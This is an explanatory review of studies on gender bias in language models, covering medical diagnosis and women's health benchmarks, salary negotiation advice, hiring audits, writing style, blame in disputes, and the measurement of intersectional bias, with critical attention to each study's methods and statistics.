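In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to July 2024. Of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias, 15 found it, though Omar and colleagues warn that studies which find nothing are less likely to be published. Several of the 16 also tested tasks other than diagnosis, such as writing recommendation letters. More recent tests of diagnosis have found much smaller differences between the sexes.

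Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, changed the patient's sex and race in 286 published quiz cases and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 72 comparisons between men and women, four were statistically significant, none of them for GPT-5, and three of the four favoured women. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results. These results therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that the models show sex bias. However, the cases were online before the developers trained the models, and if a model had memorised the answers, changing the patient's sex may have affected its diagnoses less.

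*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit using dental X-rays, found no effect of sex in GPT-5.4 and tiny effects in two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognoses 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 0.014 points worse. With 25,380 assessments, even differences too small to matter to a patient can be statistically significant. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found a larger difference, with models diagnosing anorexia less often in women than in men, contrary to the usual stereotype.

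The product closest to ordinary use is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public, including on how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 960 responses to 60 vignettes and found no significant effect of the patient's sex, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a meaningful difference. The main emergency cases were an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, not a heart attack, where doctors' record with women is a particular concern. In just over half of the responses to those emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

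In these newer results, the prompt states the patient's sex. The latest models in the tests of invented patients, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so the improvement in diagnosis is weak evidence about whether today's models still write mostly male cases. Comparing a man with a woman also doesn't show whether models treat a patient whose sex isn't stated more like the man or the woman. Horiuchi and colleagues list the lack of a version without the patient's sex as a limitation. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes such versions, along with treatment decisions from human readers for comparison.

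## Answers to questions about women's health

Gender swap tests, such as the one Krieger and colleagues ran on hospital notes, only work for conditions that both sexes can have, so they can't be used for questions about pre-eclampsia or the menopause. Several research teams have therefore collected questions about women's health and graded models' answers for accuracy and safety. These tests can show that a model gives women bad answers, but most lack the comparison needed to show that women get worse answers than men.

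### Why 60% is not an everyday error rate

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built with 17 experts from the United States and Europe, including physicians, pharmacists and researchers. The experts wrote 345 questions, and a model chosen at random from a set of 13 answered each one. They rejected 143 of the answers and gave their reasons. A review then removed duplicates, questions that weren't specific to women, and questions where the model's error was too minor to matter, which left the 96 questions in the benchmark.

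The 13 models failed these 96 questions about 60% of the time. GPT-5 did best, with 53.1% of its answers approved, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 47.9%. Ministral 8B came last with 27.1%. The margin of error for GPT-5 is about 10 percentage points, so its lead over the next few models may be due to chance.

The benchmark includes only questions that a model had already failed, so the 60% figure is easy to misread. In the first round, the failure rate was 27.8% (96 of 345), or 41% counting as failures the 47 rejected answers that the review dropped.

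Suppose every model fails about 28% of the original questions. If the questions that one model fails were no harder than average for the others, those models would fail about 28% of the selected questions too. If all the models failed exactly the same questions, they would fail 100% of the selected questions. The observed 60% is between these two figures, so it largely reflects how much the models' failures overlap.

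The experts were looking for flaws, so even the 27.8% rate doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. In *AI chatbots miss urgent issues in queries about women's health*, Jonathan H. Chen of Stanford University says he "wouldn't hang on the 60 per cent number", because the sample was small and wasn't meant to represent what patients or doctors usually ask. Chen also finds some of the expected answers too cautious. In his example, a model fails if it doesn't immediately suspect pre-eclampsia when a woman has a headache after giving birth.

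Results on more ordinary questions can look much better. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* tested models on 11 patient questions about functional hypothalamic amenorrhea, in which periods stop because of stress, weight loss or heavy exercise. ChatGPT 4.0 answered nine accurately, and ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini each answered eight.

The grading of the Women's Health Benchmark, however, undercounts bad answers. A single evaluator with a PhD in clinical sciences checked all the answers and could reject one only if it repeated the exact error that an expert had originally found, so an answer with a different dangerous mistake passed.

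Gruber and colleagues describe failure to recognise urgency as a weakness of every model. Only nine of the 96 questions test this, but the concern is still reasonable. The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* describes a survey in which 9% of women who had experienced gynaecological problems had sought information from AI tools. Of those who had used AI tools, 24% felt reassured that they didn't need to worry, and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor. The survey can't show how often the reassurance was wrong.

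One published example from the benchmark closely resembles a male default. A clinician describes "a patient" with acute heart failure, mentions two heart tones on an ultrasound scan and asks which ACE inhibitor to give. The patient's sex is unstated, but the second heartbeat belongs to a fetus, which these drugs can harm. The model recommended one anyway, and its answer listed pregnancy as a reason to avoid the drug but did not identify this patient as pregnant. However, this is something of a trick question, because it asks which ACE inhibitor to give when the right answer is none.

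### Do women's questions get worse answers?

Gaps in medical research on women are a good reason to expect worse answers to women's health questions, but the Women's Health Benchmark can't confirm this because it has no matching questions about men. Tests of general health questions also find high failure rates. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on a study in which experts rated 49.6% of chatbot answers as problematic. Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health showed that missed urgency isn't limited to women's questions either.

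In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on questions closer to what people type into a search engine, such as "How should I treat pregnancy acne?" Of the 222 questions, 74 were about women's health, 73 about children and 75 about internal medicine. Doctors judged 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama models problematic, and between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. These rates pool all three areas, and the models date from 2024. The results suggest that a substantial error rate on women's health questions doesn't necessarily reflect a gender gap.

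Direct comparisons are rare and limited. *CLIMB* (2024) tested whether models linked diagnoses that only one sex can have with the right sex. Llama 3 8B scored 0.80 on female-only diagnoses and 0.03 on male-only ones, while Mistral 7B scored 0.13 and 0.81. These opposite results suggest that each model leaned towards one sex, not that both knew less about women's conditions. Both models are small and old, and the differences behind their choices were often tiny. *Chatbots and Diabetes* gave four chatbots male and female versions of a prompt and found no significant difference in answer length, which is a poor guide to accuracy.

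### Grading answers on 23 criteria

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, tested 22 models on 47 scenarios, such as a fever three days after egg retrieval or the dose of folic acid for a woman taking the epilepsy drug valproate. Its rubric allows partial credit and has 23 criteria, including accuracy, completeness and adherence to guidelines, with heavier penalties for safety failures.

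The best model scored 72.1%. GPT-4o scored 44.6%, GPT-4.1 51.8% and GPT-5.4 66.8%, which suggests clear progress between generations. Incomplete answers still earn points, so a score isn't the percentage of answers that were fully correct, and it can't be compared with approval rates on the Women's Health Benchmark. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, uses runs from March, so it includes no models released after March.

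Clinicians and other specialists wrote the reference answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers, including its own. To check its grades, Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5.4, another of the tested models, as a second judge. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916), but they agreed on whether an individual answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect only 51.6% of the time.

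Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the overall labels, kappa was 0.238, which implies that chance would have produced about 36% agreement. WHBench is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

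On the equity criteria, all 22 models did well on inclusive language, scoring between 78.0% and 92.9%. But they seldom mentioned social circumstances that affect care, such as difficulty getting to a clinic, and scored between 0.7% and 19.1% on that criterion. This fits a pattern seen elsewhere, in which models avoid offensive wording more reliably than they adapt the substance of an answer. Kappa matters even more for these criteria, because the judges agreed on 91.7% of the grades when about 90% agreement was expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.153, so readers should put little trust in the exact equity scores.

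WHBench also can't detect whether a model leaves women out of its answers when the prompt doesn't mention them, because its instructions tell every model to act as a doctor specialising in women's health and not to ask clarifying questions.

### Who the answer assumes is asking

*Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) tested two models on questions whose answers depend on the user's age, sex or location, including some about abortion and birth control. It compared each model's default answer, given without details about the user, with its answers when the prompt included those details. About 60% of the default answers were more similar to the answer for a woman than to the one for a man, and they were most similar to answers for someone aged 18 to 30. The lean toward women was statistically significant for only one of the models, GPT-3.5, and may partly reflect the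 choice of topics.

The apparent default user was therefore young and slightly more often a woman. This could matter for a question about bleeding, which can mean something different after menopause. Draelos and colleagues told their graders to mark down a chatbot that answers a question about "period bleeding" without asking whether the patient has gone through menopause.

Telling a model that the reader is a woman can bring out information that a general text leaves out. In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite seven public handouts on preventing heart disease for a 55-year-old man and a 55-year-old woman. The new versions were more specific to each sex. However, the prompt asked for sex-specific risk factors and symptoms, which few patients would think to do. Khan and Vaidean also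 warn that the rewrites may carry gender bias.

### One concern in many wordings

Patients may describe the same problem in clinical terms, in everyday language or only indirectly. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognises the concern however it is described. It contains 90 cases about menstruation, hormonal conditions or fertility, each written in six versions: standard, clinical, lay, indirect, worried and deliberately short of detail. This gives 540 messages per language, including matched French and Arabic versions that native speakers checked.

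In the main test, Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, an open model with nine billion parameters, had to identify the type of concern, decide how urgent it was and recognise when it needed more information. It assigned 71.8% of the 174 English messages labelled as needing a doctor to routine care. It gave all six versions of a case the same urgency 64% of the time and the same type of concern only 16% of the time, so wording strongly affected its interpretation.

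A computer rule, rather than clinicians, set the urgency labels by looking for keywords in the answer that accompanied each original question, so the 71.8% measures disagreement with that rule rather than confirmed danger to patients. The 174 messages also come from only 29 cases, and the 29 versions with missing details kept the label of the full case. Even if the model assigned all 29 of those to routine care, it also assigned about 66% of the remaining 145 to routine care.

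Albattra and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on women's health material in English, French and Arabic. The table shows the share of see-a-doctor messages that each version assigned to routine care.

| Model | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuned in three languages | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuned with corrected labels | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

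The jump to 99.4% came from a mistake in the training labels. The labelling rule searched for English keywords, but the researchers had also applied it to French and Arabic translations. A translated answer that told a woman to see a doctor often contained none of those keywords, so the rule labelled it routine. The model learned that French and Arabic messages were almost always routine.

Albattra and colleagues corrected the error by applying each label from the English original to both translations. They changed nothing else in the procedure, so the result is good evidence that the faulty labels caused the collapse. The same mistake could equally have affected questions about men's health.

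After the faulty training, the model gave all six French versions of a case the same urgency 98% of the time, up from 54%, because it rated nearly every case routine. This consistency, a common measure of reliability, would have hidden the problem. Correcting the labels reduced it to 47% but made the model better at identifying messages that needed a doctor.

The correction did not restore the model's ability to flag missing information. The original model flagged 86% of the English messages with details removed. Fine-tuning on English alone cut this to 4%, and both multilingual versions flagged none. Quadrupling the number of English training examples that needed clarification did not help. All the versions tested came from one small model, so it is unknown whether larger commercial models lose this ability in the same way.

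### When the rubric assumes an American patient

HerHealthEval treats a difference in urgency between languages as an error, but some medical answers should vary by place. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) distinguishes between adapting what a model recommends and adapting how it explains the recommendation. A benchmark that allows neither kind of adaptation can penalise an answer that is right for its location.

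*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with points for desirable content and deductions for errors. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In an invented example, a rubric gives 5 points for saying that breastfeeding in public is legal, 3 for tips on privacy and 7 for describing American law. An answer that is complete for a woman in India but omits American law would earn 8 of 15 points, or 53%.

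Dey and colleagues found 637 HealthBench questions on sexual and reproductive health and gave the 330 single-message questions to Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244. HealthBench's automated grader consistently gave the answers low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several highly.

| Question | What Myna Bolo answered | What the rubric wanted |
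|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding in public | No law against it in India; use a shawl for privacy | American protections and differences between countries |
| Safe fish in pregnancy | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu | Fish typical of the American market |
| Cost of an IUD | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | American insurance and prices in dollars |

The criticism of the rubric is convincing in these cases, at least for a chatbot that serves only Mumbai. A general chatbot may not know where its user lives, so mentioning differences between countries can be sensible. In The Eve Appeal's survey, only 27% of the women who used ChatGPT had told it they were in the UK.

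Other examples are weaker. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed and cried every day, and asked for medicines and home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The rubric required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues considered this requirement inappropriate, partly because antidepressants require a prescription in India. But they also require one in the United States, and a chatbot can mention a treatment without prescribing it.

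Another user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo interpreted 48 as hours, but the rubric treated it as the user's age and required information about the approach to menopause. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot's interpretation because they designed the chatbot for women before menopause. Both interpretations are plausible, and the safest response would be to ask the user what 48 meant. If it was her age, the chatbot overlooked an older woman because of an assumption in its design.

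The study doesn't report the scores or how many were low because of American assumptions. Its co-authors include the two reviewers who analysed the answers and staff of the foundation that built the chatbot.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) measured the effect of such assumptions more systematically, though for health questions in general. Japanese doctors adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japan's healthcare system, and the researchers compared the results with those from a plain machine translation. The grader's verdict flipped on 17.7% of the criteria that changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. But the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two versions ranked about 91% of pairs of models in the same order. Foreign assumptions can therefore make individual grades wrong without much changing the overall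 results. The effect could be larger in India, or for a chatbot built for local users.

Judges who know the local context are not necessarily more lenient. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, collected about 14,000 questions in Nepali from more than 9,000 people. Reproductive health experts judged only 35.1% of the answers to be accurate, adequate and free of major problems with usability or safety. Recommending a contraceptive that isn't available in Nepal, for example, could count as a fault. GPT-3.5 generated the answers in 2023 and 2024, some with the help of Nepali health booklets, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

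## Advice and writing about work, pay and money

Salary advice suits a gender swap test better than pregnancy advice because a man and a woman can ask the same question. In recent tests, chatbots told women to ask for less money than men with the same qualifications. But most recent models slightly favour women when deciding whom to interview, and models blame men more than women for the same bad behaviour.

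### Lower salary targets for women

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested how chatbots advise people preparing to negotiate a job offer. They sent 86,000 queries in two experiments and compared the advice given to men and women with the same job and experience.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on what managers had typed into a negotiation coaching tool. The user stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The recommended salary averaged $2,408 higher for men and was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job.

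In the second experiment, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. Born and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The gap averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Without Claude, the average is about $2,500.

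In an earlier study described in FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025), GPT-4o mini and versions of Claude, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral also suggested lower salaries for women. The researchers warn that the risk grows as chatbots remember more about their users. A woman who mentioned her gender in an old conversation could get different salary advice months later without knowing why.

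### Childcare for women, shares for men

The advice to women and men also differed in what else it suggested asking for. In the open-ended experiment, it mentioned retirement and health benefits about equally often for both. But 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women, while 61% of the mentions of stock options and 64% of the mentions of severance pay were in advice to men.

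In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 items from most to least important to negotiate. Remote or hybrid work had an odds ratio of 2.32 in favour of women. If it reached the top five in 30% of the men's lists, for example, that ratio would put it in the top five in about 50% of the women's. Parental leave had a similar odds ratio, 2.26. Stock options (0.61) and help with relocation (0.63) had the ratios most in favour of men.

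Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models' rankings followed these associations closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.71, although no prompt mentioned children or other caring duties.

The models may be predicting women's preferences, since women may on average value flexible work more than men do. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is still discrimination. The prediction argument is also weaker for salaries than for the list of items, because although someone who values flexibility might accept lower pay in exchange for it, none of these users had offered to.

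### Pay estimates and recommendations by AI recruiters

Language models have also favored men when acting as recruiters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral all estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

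However, the résumés also differed in their descriptions, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name and pronouns, the researchers also paired each gender's name and pronouns with the other gender's descriptions in 300 résumés. The male-typed descriptions raised the estimate in every case. With the descriptions held constant, a man's name and pronouns raised it in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert with fairness training. Where the name and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

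In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that models wrote reference letters in gendered language. Their paper's title contrasts Kelly, "a warm person", with Joseph, "a role model". Keita and colleagues also had models write recommendations of up to three sentences in their résumé experiment. Recommendations for women had more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness, but the difference shrank sharply when the researchers excluded the descriptive words they had put into the résumés. Names and pronouns alone seldom had a significant effect.

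The models were therefore mostly repeating gendered wording already in the résumé. Repeating it can still harm a woman whose former manager described her as "supportive" rather than "decisive", but that is a different fault from inventing it. The recommendations were short and most of the models were old, so the result is only a rough guide to how current models write full letters.

### When only the writing style suggests a woman

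A user's writing style can also hint at their gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we" instead of "I". The other was direct and used fewer of these features.

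The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. The models generally wrote plainer, less formal text in response to the women's style, although the results varied by model and were weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27.

They measured formality with a score based on parts of speech:

$$F = \frac{N - V + 100}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and $V$ is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for the women's style and 63.1 for the men's. Moving about three words in every hundred from one group to the other would produce that gap. For job applications, the scores were 66.0 and 67.7.

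These differences are small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with names added, the women's style lowered the school grade level of the writing by about a third of a grade for emails and less than half a grade for job applications. Length did not differ significantly. Plainer writing is also not necessarily worse, especially in an email.

The rewritten prompts probably also exaggerate how people write. Email requests in the women's style contained nine hedges on average, whereas about 5% of real prompts in the same collection contained any. Human readers rated the women's style less realistic than the men's, at 3.35 versus 4.33 on a five-point scale.

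Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just mirroring the user, because the style of a prompt only weakly predicted the style of the reply. But weak mirroring could produce a small difference. The prompts differed in formality by about 15 points and GPT-4's emails by about three, so the model may just have reproduced a fifth of the difference between the prompts.

It is also unclear whether the models treated the style as a sign of gender. When the researchers asked for the text to be signed with a man's or a woman's name, the name had virtually no effect, so a man who hedges would presumably get the same plain email. Names did affect salary advice in Born and colleagues' experiment, so a cue that makes little difference in one task can matter in another.

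News coverage made the finding sound stronger than it is. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, quotes Van Koevering saying that an AI judge chose the output from the men's style "most of the time". The paper reports 105 such comparisons, all of GPT-4's replies. On competence, the judge preferred the men's style in 25, preferred the women's in 11, and called 67 a tie. It did not prefer the men's style in a majority of comparisons on seniority, intelligence or power either.

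### Messages aimed at men and at women

Advertisers and campaigners can ask a model to write for a particular audience. For *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy to men and women of different ages. The main test used 1,320 messages.

The words most typical of each audience followed gender stereotypes, including about money. The words for men included "market" and "success" from GPT-4o, "wallet" from Llama and "cash" from Mistral. The words for women included "home" and "comfort" from GPT-4o, "mother" from Llama and "grandchild" from Mistral. These lists contain the words whose use differed most between the audiences, so they show the direction of a difference better than its size.

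Messages for women scored as more formal in all three models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Llama. Messages for men sounded more certain. Islam measured this as

$$M = \frac{C - H}{C + H}$$

where $C$ counts words such as "will" and "must", and $H$ counts words such as "might" and "could". GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the other two models had gaps of similar size. However, the measure also counts "can" as a hedge. A message telling women that "together, we can power our homes and careers" got the lowest possible score, although it is hardly hesitant. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect a taste for slogans about working together.

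Islam also combined certainty, commands and energetic verbs into an overall persuasion score. Messages to men scored significantly higher in GPT-4o and Llama but not in Mistral, which used significantly more commands in messages to women. Because the prompts specified the audience, the study is evidence about stereotypes, not about whom a model assumes it is addressing.

### Hiring decisions that favour women

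Recent hiring audits have mostly found the opposite of what the salary studies did. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite applicants for entry-level American jobs to a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the 12 later models, two showed no clear difference and ten favoured women, by between 0.18 points and the 5.80 points of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the study's only 2023 model, so others of that age may have behaved differently. Most individual decisions did not depend on gender. Even GPT-3.5 gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of the pairs.

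Other audits have found a preference for women too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. It also cites a contrary result, in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when screening résumés for male-dominated fields.

A University of Washington study found that résumé screening by language models favored men. Dunham reports that men's and women's names did equally well in 37% of the study's 27 tests. According to Keita and colleagues, women's names did better in 11.1%, which leaves about 52% in which men's names did better. The study used embedding models, which rank documents by comparing their word vectors and do not write an answer. An employer's résumé search software could therefore have a different bias from the chatbot that assesses the résumés.

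### More blame for men

Models also treat women more gently in disputes. *Harsher on Male?* introduces GAMA-Bench, a benchmark of 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for a response. Each scenario has one version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". In one, the user runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and has diverted money meant for winter sugar supplies. Others involve controlling a partner's money, sabotaging their career or taking credit for a colleague's work.

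All ten models were harsher on men. In conflicts between couples, they put all the blame on men about 23 percentage points more often, used about 3.3 more punitive words per answer and showed women more empathy. In public disputes, including those at work, the gap in full blame was only about 6 points. The table shows how often four of the models put all the blame on the user.

| Model | Couples, man | Couples, woman | Public, man | Public, woman |
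|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, including its own, but the choice of judge made little difference. When GPT-5.4 rescored them, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons.

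The larger gap for couples is harder to interpret, because changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. Models could be harsher towards men who behave badly, more protective of women who suffer from it, or both. The public scenarios don't specify the other person's gender, so their smaller gap is better evidence that the user's own gender matters.

*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a follow-up study that changed each person's gender separately in 11,270 disputes from Reddit. The odds of blaming the person who asked for judgement were 9% to 52% lower, depending on the model, if that person was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high if the other person was a woman. Gender changed only a minority of the verdicts. Protectiveness towards the other person seems to explain a good part of the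 gap in couples' conflicts.

### How one model can lean both ways

A model can favour women in one task and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on the same 120 résumés with different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women and usually rated women as better qualified. Yet all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average.

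For example, if a model hired 50 of 100 men, it would hire about 57 of 100 women with the same résumés. But with a pay gap of 3%, slightly more than the study's overall gap, it would offer each of those women 97 cents for every dollar it offered a man.

Together, the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues and the salary experiment by Born and colleagues, which tested three of the same models, show the same pattern in newer models.

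| Model | Invitation to interview | Recommended salary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favours women | $1,594 higher for men |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear difference | Higher for men |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear difference | Higher for men |

A likely reason is that the tasks draw on different parts of a model's training. Accepting or rejecting a named applicant resembles textbook examples of discrimination, and Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when they detect a risk of bias. Salary questions have no obvious right answer, and models learn from text that describes a world in which women earn less. None of these studies changed a model's training to test this explanation.

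A single stereotype could also both favour and disadvantage women. A model that associates women with care and vulnerability might excuse a woman's bad behaviour and also advise her to negotiate parental leave instead of shares. Most of the invented workers described earlier were women in stereotyped jobs, so there too, generating more women than men did not remove the stereotype.

### Advice for a user of unstated gender

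The salary experiments show that models treat men and women differently, but not whether models treat a user of unknown gender as a man or a woman. Born and colleagues did not test prompts that left gender out.

A male default could help some women. If a model gives users of unspecified gender the advice it would give a man, a woman who doesn't mention her gender will get a higher salary target than if she had. She may also get less information about parental leave, which is a disadvantage only if she wants to take leave.

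General financial advice can contain a male default that a gender swap would not reveal. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone that saving $3,600 a year from age 25 to 65, with growth of 3% a year above inflation, will produce about $271,000. Someone who stops work and saves nothing for ten years from age 30 will have only about $185,000. The break removes a quarter of the contributions but nearly a third of the final sum, because earlier savings have longer to grow. For anyone who took that break, the chatbot's figure would be almost 50% too high.

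## Measuring bias when gender combines with other attributes

Most of the tests described so far compare men with women, so each result is an average over all the women in the test. That average can show only mild bias even when some of the women fare very badly.

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses a court case in which this problem decided the outcome. Five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. All the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. But the company employed white women in its offices and Black men in its factories, so it could show that it hired both women and Black people. The court refused to let the five sue on behalf of Black women in particular, and ruled for the company.

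### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a model shortlists job applicants at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 55% |
| Older | 50% | 30% |

A main effect is the average difference that one attribute makes. Women's rates are 5 points below men's among the young and 20 points below among the old, so the main effect of gender is −12.5 points if both age groups count equally. If nine in ten applicants are young, the overall gap between men and women is only 6.5 points, far smaller than the 20-point gap for older women.

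An interaction is the part of a result that the separate attributes don't predict. Compared with young men, young women lose 5 points and older men lose 10. If those losses simply added up, the model would shortlist 45% of older women. It shortlists 30%, so the interaction is −15 points. In symbols,

$$I = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

where the first subscript is 1 for women and the second is 1 for older applicants. Here that is 30 − 55 − 50 + 60 = −15.

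Many studies report odds ratios instead of percentage points. The odds are the probability of being shortlisted divided by the probability of not being shortlisted, which gives 1.5 for young men, 1.22 for young women, 1 for older men and 0.43 for older women. On this scale effects multiply, so the interaction is (0.43 × 1.5) / (1.22 × 1), or 0.53. A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so older women do worse than predicted on both scales.

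The two scales can also show interactions in opposite directions. Suppose a stricter model shortlists 20% of young men, 10% of young women, 10% of older men and 4% of older women. Subtracting the gender and age gaps from the rate for young men predicts 0% for older women, so their actual rate is 4 points higher than predicted. Multiplying the odds ratios predicts 4.7%, so their actual rate is slightly lower than predicted, with an interaction odds ratio of 0.84. According to *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, except when an effect reverses between groups. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if both attributes affect the outcome, there is always an interaction on at least one scale.

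A claim that a model shows "no interaction" means little without the scale used to measure it. Percentage points are better when the concern is how many people are rejected, because −15 points means 15 more rejections for every 100 older women.

### When "worse than each group" is only addition

In many audits, a bias counts as intersectional if people with two attributes fare worse than people with only one of them. In the first example, a rate of 45% for older women would meet this definition because it is lower than the rates for young women and older men, even though the separate effects of age and gender fully account for it.

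Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often this rule misleads. They built 150 artificial datasets from real model answers, keeping the separate effect of each attribute but removing every interaction between attributes. The rule still flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of attribute values in each dataset. The usual significance test doesn't help, because it only checks whether identity matters at all, and main effects alone are enough to produce a significant result.

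Their alternative fits a regression that adds up the effects of all the attributes, then checks whether the answers for a pair differ from its prediction by more than chance would explain. It flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset. It found 84% of the interactions the researchers planted, compared with 32% for the older rule with a corrected significance test.

Thirteen open models rated 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questions about personality and mental health. The new method flagged 3.0% of the pairs and the older rule flagged 7.1%, but only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the most interactions in every model.

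However, the interactions were small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model gave a queer transgender person 0.28 fewer points than the separate effects of the two labels would add up to, and in most models this difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of all flagged pairs were flagged again with a new sample of people. The method also produced false positives in 20% of artificial datasets with whole-number answers, the kind the models gave, although its target was 5%.

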